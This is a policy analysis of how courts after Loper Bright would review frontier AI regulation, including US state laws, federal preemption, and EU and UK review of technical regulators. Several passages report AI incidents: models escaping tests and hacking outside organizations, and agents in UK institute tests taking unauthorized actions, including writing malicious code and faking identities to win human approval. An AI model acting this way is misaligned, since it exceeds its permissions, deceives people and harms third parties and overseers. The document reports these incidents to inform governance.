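Catastrophic risk provides a separate argument for deference. If a court wrongly strikes down a good safety rule, a disaster may happen before anyone can replace it, whereas wrongly upholding a bad rule costs companies money until the agency or Congress corrects it. Mark and Scher note that governments have usually responded to new dangers after the damage was done, as when the US created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher think such a response may come too late for an AI system that people can no longer control.

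Whether the argument works depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost. Suppose a judge thinks a rule is equally likely to be good or bad. A good rule would prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, while a bad one would waste $500 million a month. If both mistakes would last equally long, keeping the rule is the better bet as long as the monthly chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 20,000, or about 1 in 1,700 a year. Someone who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously at all would probably put the chance higher. But if the catastrophe would cost only $1 billion, about the smallest amount of property damage that the FRONTIER Act would treat as catastrophic, the monthly chance would have to be above 50 percent.

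The argument is therefore strong for the worst outcomes and weak for most others. It also assumes that a bad rule is as easy to remove as a good one is to restore. In practice, an agency may need years to repeal a rule, and large developers that have already paid to comply may want to keep it because it burdens their smaller rivals. If a bad rule lasted ten times as long as the delay to a good one, the break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 170 a year. A bad rule could also increase the danger, for example by making developers spend their time on an outdated test instead of a better one.

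Deference can also protect an agency that refuses to regulate. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it thought the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate them. The Supreme Court found the text clear and rejected that reading. If the text had been ambiguous, *Chevron* deference might have protected the agency's refusal. An agency that decided a new AI law did not cover some dangerous kind of model could have used the same protection. *Loper Bright* removes that protection, although courts still rarely order an agency to enforce a law.

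The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is also a warning about deference. The government invoked national security to punish the company for keeping two safety limits, and Lin called this an "empty invocation". If judges deferred whenever officials said the stakes were enormous, officials would have a reason to say so more often.

Courts can also respond to irreversible harm without deferring to an agency on what a statute means. A judge can leave a rule in force during a lawsuit if suspending it might cause irreparable damage. If the agency loses because it explained its decision badly, the judge can sometimes keep the rule in place while the agency tries again. These options protect against the worst delays, but they do not help much when the court finds that Congress never gave the agency the power it used.

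### How would courts review an order to block a model?

Courts would have much to interpret in the Commerce Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk." Stan reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a similar power, but by September 2026 they had not settled its scope and disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on chemistry papers, and a test with volunteers suggests that the model helps people plan biological attacks. The Secretary suspends the model. The developer sues, arguing that the risk is not "imminent" because no known group is preparing an attack and building a weapon would take months.

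The court will have to find the best reading of "imminent" unless the final law defines the word or leaves its meaning to the Secretary's judgment. The word ordinarily means "about to happen," which favors the developer. The Secretary could reply that a power to prevent catastrophes would be useless if officials had to wait until someone was building a weapon, and either side could win. Chevron deference might not have helped the Secretary here, because an emergency order usually involves neither a rulemaking nor a formal hearing. It would have helped more if the department had already defined the word in a rule.

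Congress could avoid most of this dispute by letting the Secretary suspend a model that "in the Secretary's judgment" poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Courts would probably read those words as delegating discretion, and agencies usually win such cases. A general power to issue regulations carrying out the law might not be enough. In December 2025 a federal appeals court declined to treat an agency's general rulemaking power as a reason to defer to its interpretation, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Lesko v. United States* (2025).

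The court would review the test results under the more lenient arbitrary-and-capricious standard. A judge would have some reason to trust government experts' account of a test they had run themselves. But if the developer had run the test, the government might have to block the model using evidence that the developer had designed and could dispute. Judges might also defer to predictions about terrorism, as the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon's predictions about Claude.

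A blocking order might also violate the First Amendment, and judges decide that question without deferring to the agency. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In case courts disagree, Mark and Scher recommend that any approval system have clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that the government bear the burden of justifying a refusal. An order banning the publication of AI research would face a much stricter test. The government would generally have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

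In 1979 a federal judge applied such a test and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that a mistake could endanger "the right of life itself". The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An order against one AI developer could likewise become pointless if another developer released an equally capable open-weight model.

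Orders to correct a model's faults could also be struck down as too vague. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonably designed" data security program. The court found the order unenforceable because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to give a model "reasonable safeguards" could fail for the same reason. The government would do better to order the developer to block a particular kind of chemistry question or withdraw a particular fine-tuned version. To write such an order quickly, it would need staff who understood the model.

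If the department wrote general rules about when it would block models, developers may now find it harder to challenge those rules before the department applies them. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on homemade gun kits because at least some of the kits it covered were clearly firearms. Under the same approach, a developer could lose a challenge to a whole rule if the rule was lawful for even a few models. *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2025) argues that such a deferential standard cannot be reconciled with *Loper Bright*, and reports that government lawyers have begun to rely on it.

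The first few weeks in court may matter most for a developer whose model is already suspended. On March 11, 2026, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to pause its exclusion, and the judges refused on April 8. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's use of AI during a war. A court would probably reason the same way if the government had credible evidence that a suspended model could help someone build a weapon.

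The court then expedited Anthropic's case, but the decision still came 200 days after the first filing. If the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, it would more than triple in that time. If a developer is denied a pause and wins its lawsuit six months later, the model it wins the right to release might be outdated by then.

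## Has frontier AI governance moved to the states?

Most binding rules on frontier AI in the United States now come from three states, but the end of Chevron deference probably did not cause this. States acted mainly because Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and California's first attempt began before Loper Bright, the ruling that ended Chevron deference. The ruling may matter more for defending state laws, since federal agencies that try to override them can no longer count on courts to defer to them.

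### What the three laws require

California, New York and Illinois based their laws on nearly the same template. Each law covers "frontier developers", meaning those that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose model, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has more duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Smaller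 frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses. Both groups must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, finalized in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds registration and a new state AI office funded by large developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer.

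| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
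| Who recommends new definitions | Department of Technology, from 2027 | State AI office, from 2028 | Emergency management agency, from 2029 |
| Who can change the definitions | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |

None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk or lets officials block a model's release. If a developer fine-tunes a model on chemistry papers, its own framework must explain how it decides whether the change is substantial enough to require a new report. The state can penalize the developer for breaking its framework or misleading the public about the risk. The Illinois auditors check whether the developer complied with the law, not whether its models are safe.

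The reporting duty is also narrower than it looks. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026, several models escaped from tests and hacked other companies. If an incident like that hurts nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

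### Did Loper Bright push states to act?

The theory that frontier AI governance has moved to the states starts from the correct premise that Loper Bright does not cover state law. State agencies could therefore keep a flexibility that federal agencies had lost. A few days after the ruling, Dean Ball observed in Hyperdimensional that Chevron had "little to no bearing" on SB 1047, the AI bill that California was then considering.

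But some states had already ended deference in their own courts. Wisconsin's supreme court did so in June 2018, Florida voters did so by constitutional amendment that November, and Ohio's supreme court followed in 2022. The three states with frontier AI laws fall between full deference and none. California judges interpret statutes independently and give an agency's view a weight that depends on the circumstances, much like Skidmore respect. New York judges defer mainly when a question calls for an agency's practical knowledge. Illinois judges give substantial weight to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute but are not bound by it.

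State courts have few agency interpretations to defer to so far. In California and Illinois, the attorney general enforces the main duties by suing, and a judge decides what the law means. Only New York has an office with general power to write rules. If that office ruled that fine-tuning on dangerous chemistry always counts as a substantial modification, a state judge might well defer, because the question is partly technical. A federal agency could expect the same deference only if Congress had delegated the choice to it.

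The timing of the bills also counts against the theory. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, more than four months before Loper Bright. Federal agencies still had Chevron deference, and the Biden administration was already demanding reports from AI developers. Wiener could have anticipated the ruling, because the Supreme Court had heard arguments in January, but the bill would have made sense without it.

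Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September and appointed a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53 put their recommendations into law. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". New York's law became milder too. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which resembles Justice Gorsuch's concern about fair notice.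 If these states were compensating for weaker federal agencies, one might have expected their bills to get stronger after 2024, although the governors' objections could have hidden such an effect.

Officials gave other reasons for acting. According to the findings in SB 53, developers' voluntary safety reports were too inconsistent to protect the public. The findings do not mention federal courts or deference. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling (Daily Herald). Hochul accused Trump of an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

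Politicians rarely discuss administrative law when they sign bills, so their silence about the courts proves little. Even if Chevron had survived, there would still have been no federal safety rule for judges to defer to, because Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 and has opposed strict regulation of AI. States would have had the same reason to act. Loper Bright would be a more plausible cause if a court had struck down a federal AI rule and states had then copied that rule.

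### Can states replace federal regulation?

States have moved faster than Congress, and faster than most federal agencies would have. SB 53 took effect about six months after the experts' final report, while the important federal rules GAO traced took about four years on average. Illinois legislators introduced *SB3312* (2026) in February 2026, and the state passed a later bill with the same name into law within months.

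The states may be much slower to update these laws. All three define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has written that most of the company's 2026 models used less computation than that. If the states count computation as he does, those models are exempt from the main duties, and SB 53 merely encourages developers to report incidents involving them. State agencies can recommend a lower threshold but cannot adopt one. New York's office can write rules, but that probably does not help, because a court would not let it replace a number in the statute. Even in states where courts defer to agencies, they do so only when the statute is unclear.

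Expertise is a bigger problem. Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI office in September 2026, a little over three months before enforcement was due to begin. He was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. His experience is useful for checking whether companies follow the law, but the office would need other specialists to judge a biological weapons test. It can charge large developers for its costs, so it should be able to hire some. In November the state's attorney general also set up a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. But none of the three laws gives officials the right to test models themselves, so they will depend heavily on what developers tell them.

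The penalties are also modest. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined. Fear of bad publicity or a larger lawsuit may do more to make developers comply. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The FTC had confirmed a month earlier that it was seeking documents from the company.

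A few states can still influence developers across the country. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and few large developers would give up their customers there. Once a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California's law, people everywhere can read it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Transparency rules are easier for a state with a small staff to enforce than a licensing system would be. But they work only if someone can act on what developers disclose, and for catastrophic risk, that may have to be the federal government.

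So far, the California, New York and Illinois laws overlap much more than they conflict. The White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also described an emerging patchwork. But California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and a developer that reports every serious incident to all three states within 72 hours will meet each state's normal deadline. California and New York can also let developers satisfy their incident-reporting duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

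Real conflicts could develop later. New York's office may add reporting requirements, and courts in the three states could disagree about when a fine-tuned model is "substantially modified". The US Supreme Court could not settle that disagreement, because each state's highest court has final authority over what that state's statutes mean.

States are least able to address risks that involve classified information or other countries. The White House classified the benchmarks in its 2026 testing framework, so state officials cannot simply adopt them. All three laws exclude the federal government's lawful activities from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. States also cannot make treaties or control chip exports, and would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no US business. They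 can still exchange information, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### Can federal agencies override state laws?

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs several agencies to challenge state AI laws and preempt them, meaning displace them with federal law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July.

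A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. To override one, the administration needs a federal statute, a valid regulation issued under such a statute, or a constitutional argument that a court accepts. The order therefore told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.

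If the FCC adopted such a standard and declared that it displaced SB 53, a court would first ask whether Congress had given the FCC any power over AI models. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that agencies could receive Chevron deference even on the extent of their own authority. After *Loper Bright*, judges must decide that question themselves, and the FCC would have a weak case. Most of its power concerns communications networks, and the Sixth Circuit has held that it cannot classify even broadband as a telecommunications service. Courts held in the net neutrality cases that the FCC cannot preempt state rules in an area it has no power to regulate, so it could not displace SB 53 if it has no power over AI models.

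Loper Bright therefore gives state AI laws some protection, although less than it might seem. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about drug labels, the Supreme Court had already refused to defer to an agency's bare conclusion that federal law preempted state law. In 2024, agencies lost deference on the preliminary question of what their statute covers. That changed less for the FTC, because a policy statement would not normally have earned Chevron deference. The FTC's argument would also apply poorly to the frontier laws, which require developers to disclose risks rather than change what their models tell users.

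The Justice Department could argue instead that a state law puts too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. Judges decide such constitutional claims without deferring to an agency, and this one would be hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's welfare standards for pork sold in the state, even though most of the affected farms were outside California. Developers might do better by arguing that some of the reporting requirements violate the First Amendment.

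The protection from Loper Bright applies to lenient state laws as well as strict ones. If a state shielded developers from lawsuits over untested models, and a later administration used an old statute to override that shield, the state could also demand that a court interpret the statute independently. The ruling does not protect states from Congress, which could displace their laws directly. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a June 2026 draft would have done so for three years.

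## How do EU and UK courts treat technical regulators?

Effective technology regulation does not seem to need anything like Chevron deference. Courts in the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom decide for themselves what a statute means, much as US federal judges now do. Yet regulators in both places have forced some of the world's largest technology companies to change how they do business. Legislators gave those regulators broad powers, and judges are reluctant to redo the regulators' technical assessments. But both legislatures can pass laws more easily than Congress, so the US could not count on the same results.

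### Manifest error in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces some EU laws, including competition law. A company can challenge its decisions in the EU's lower court, the General Court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what EU law means, and the Commission's interpretation does not bind it. But if a decision rests on a complex economic or technical assessment, the judges check only that the Commission followed the right procedure, gave reasons, got its facts right and made no "manifest error", a mistake serious enough to make its conclusion implausible. They do not redo the assessment themselves.

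This review can be demanding. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, whose Tetra Pak business dominated drinks cartons, and Sidel, a leading maker of machines for plastic bottles. It feared that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to push customers toward Sidel's machines. The lower court annulled the decision, partly because it found the Commission's forecasts of growth in plastic packaging for products such as milk unconvincing. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). It accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but said judges must check that its evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", complete, and able to support the conclusion.

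In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), the EU's lower court deferred to the Commission on technical questions but not on the extent of its powers. The Commission had fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004, partly for withholding information that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows. How much information they needed was a difficult technical question, so the court reviewed the Commission's answer only for manifest error. It found none and upheld the fine. The Commission had also ordered Microsoft to pay for an independent trustee, with access to its source code, to monitor its compliance. The court struck down that order because no EU law gave the Commission the power to impose it.

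Something like Chevron deference might have saved the trustee if the law had been ambiguous. It would have made little difference to the technical finding, which a US court would also have reviewed leniently. EU legislators have since addressed a similar problem in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which expressly lets the Commission appoint outside experts and demand a model's source code.

### How much discretion can an EU agency have?

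EU courts limit how much discretion legislators can give to specialist agencies. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let private bodies run a scheme that made steel companies share the cost of imported scrap metal. An Italian company challenged what it was charged, and the Court of Justice annulled the bill in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The judges held that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not wide discretion to make policy, because that would be an "actual transfer of responsibility".

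The court applied this limit more generously in 2014. An EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a financial regulator, ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The UK, then an EU member, argued that the law gave ESMA too much discretion. The court upheld the law because it let ESMA act only if a threat to financial markets crossed borders and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and review its bans regularly.

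If the EU set up a separate AI agency with power to block models, legislators would therefore have to specify when it could use that power. For now, the AI Office, which enforces the rules on frontier models, is part of the Commission, so *Meroni* does not restrict it in the same way.

### A range of reasonable answers in the UK

British judges also treat the meaning of a statute as a question for the courts, but they sometimes find that the meaning leaves room for judgment. The leading case, *South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), concerned a bus company that had bought several rivals. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission could investigate only if the merger affected "a substantial part of the United Kingdom". The affected area had 3.2 percent of the country's population and 1.65 percent of its land, and two lower courts ruled for the company.

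The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for the regulator. Lord Mustill first decided that a "substantial" area was one large or important enough to be worth considering for the purposes of the Act. He then reasoned that sensible people could apply this test differently, so judges should step in only if the regulator's answer was "so aberrant that it cannot be classed as rational".

If a British law required safety tests for any "new model", a judge would decide what "new" means but would probably accept any rational view from the regulator on whether fine-tuning had made a particular model new. Justice Barrett suggested a similar division of labor, but US courts have not settled how much of it Loper Bright allows.

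Later cases against the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which now reviews mergers, follow the same pattern. In 2022 a specialist tribunal reviewed the CMA's order that Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images. The CMA had predicted that without the merger, Giphy might have become a serious competitor in advertising. The tribunal accepted that forecast but faulted the CMA for withholding relevant information from Meta. The CMA reconsidered and ordered the sale again. In 2023 Apple argued that the CMA had missed a statutory deadline for opening an investigation into mobile browsers. The tribunal agreed, and the Court of Appeal later reversed its decision, but both treated the deadline as a legal question for judges.

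Parliament can also decide how closely judges review a regulator's decisions. Telecoms companies could once appeal many decisions by Ofcom, the communications regulator, on their merits. In 2017 Parliament told the tribunal to apply the more lenient principles of judicial review instead. The tribunal's panels can include economists as well as lawyers, which partly addresses Justice Kagan's worry about judges' expertise.

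### What the Commission can do about AI

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce dangers such as chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can evaluate models, require companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company that refuses to supply information or blocks an evaluation can be fined for that alone.

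*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets European Commission officials demand a model's weights and source code, and at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the officials looked at. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a violation and sees a risk of serious damage. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

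A company can challenge any of these decisions in court, but a Commission decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. This matters for catastrophic risk because a restriction on a dangerous model would normally continue to apply while the case is heard. In 2004 the president of the lower court refused to suspend the order against Microsoft. Judges have more control over fines, which the Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase.

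The Commission's technical capacity is still small. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and The Next Web counted only 36 people in the unit that holds the new powers. They can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents in October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Access to models has improved. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had two frontier models to test, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

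### An adjustable threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under these rules but not under the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is 10^26. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not create such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with 10^25 operations or fewer as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

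The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law. *Article 51* says the Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

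Even so, the Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had called the threshold outdated and dozens of models were about to cross it, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. No court had prevented a change, so the delay shows that a flexible statute can allow a regulator to keep up with technology without ensuring that it does.

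### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

The first major dispute over the Commission's new powers concerns the kind of question where Chevron deference used to matter. It arose from the Hugging Face hack and a separate incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

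On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. It had not opened them by December 6. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

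The companies' best defense may be the Act's research exemption. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not cover these incidents. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. A Commission official replied that the AI Office will not police testing itself, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

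The Act's wording gives Scannell a strong argument. It defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its "intended purpose", and neither company intended its model to hack anyone. The words about real-world testing also fit a planned trial outside the laboratory better than an accident.

The Commission has other arguments, though. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that a developer may put a system into service by using it for its own work, even without releasing it. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff were already using the escaped models in the EU for ordinary work, the exemption might have ended. Pistillo also notes that once the Act covers a model, the developer's duty to manage its risks extends back to the development stage. But he wrote before the escapes and considers it an open question whether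 the Act covers internal use.

A rule like Chevron would help the Commission here, but the Court of Justice will decide for itself what the law means. That does not necessarily favor the companies, because EU judges give great weight to a law's purpose as well as its words. They might think it odd for a law about large-scale harm to ignore a model that causes such harm just before release. If the Commission wins on that point and finds that a developer's containment was inadequate, the court would review that finding only for manifest error.

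### Testing by consent in the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests frontier models but has no general statutory power over developers. It cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release, so judges have few of its decisions to review.

The institute's tests can still be valuable. Euronext reports that in one set of 122 runs, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 actions that the testers had not authorized, and Anthropic's agent took 17 of them. One agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to persuade a person to approve it. Anthropic confirmed that the agent was its own, thanked the institute and started an investigation, but a less cooperative company could have ignored the finding.

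If the UK Parliament wanted to give an AI regulator binding powers, it could copy a 2024 law on digital markets. That law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) write rules for individual companies that have "strategic market status", which the CMA gave Google and Apple in October 2025. Because the law grants this power explicitly, the CMA doesn't have to rely on judges to accept a creative reading of an old statute.

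### The three systems compared

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles what a law means? | Courts, unless Congress delegates the choice | Court of Justice | Courts, though a loose term can leave the regulator some choice |
| Who judges technical facts? | The agency, under arbitrary-and-capricious review | The Commission, under manifest error review | The regulator, unless its judgment is irrational |
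| Who can update a national or EU-wide frontier AI threshold? | Congress would first have to create one | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Parliament would first have to create one |
| Can officials compel access to frontier models for safety tests? | Not under any general AI law | Yes, since August 2026 | Not under any general AI law |

The three systems are fairly similar in the first two rows. The EU differs in the last two because it passed an AI statute, not because its judges defer more on the law. This suggests that a good AI law would help a US regulator more than restoring Chevron deference would.

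### Could the US rely on the same approach?

Losing in court does less harm to a regulator if legislators can easily fix the law. A British government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, and in April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency law in a single day to keep a steelworks open. If British judges misread an AI statute, ministers could have it amended within weeks. In the US, a fix would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. So an American who thinks Congress is too gridlocked to make such fixes can accept that Europe manages without Chevron deference and still want it in the US.

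The EU falls somewhere in between. No president can veto its laws, and the Council usually needs only a qualified majority of governments. The AI Act still took more than three years, from April 2021 to June 2024, and legislators had to add most of its rules on general-purpose models along the way. Amending it took only about eight months. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and governments were still negotiating them in March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The final version passed in July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, so quick legislation can also weaken protection.

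A government that can pass laws easily may still not pass one. In July 2024 the UK government said it would seek binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but the AI Security Institute still lacks general powers over them.

Evidence from competition cases may also be a poor guide to AI. Courts have had decades to settle how they review mergers, whereas the Commission's powers over frontier models are four months old and no court has ruled on how it uses them. EU litigation can be slow. The case against Microsoft lasted another three and a half years after the Commission's decision. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the Court of Justice confirmed only in 2024 that the fine was invalid.

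Foreign pressure could limit the Commission more than EU courts do. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. The developers the Commission would most need to restrain are American, so it might hesitate to block a model even if it expected to win in court.
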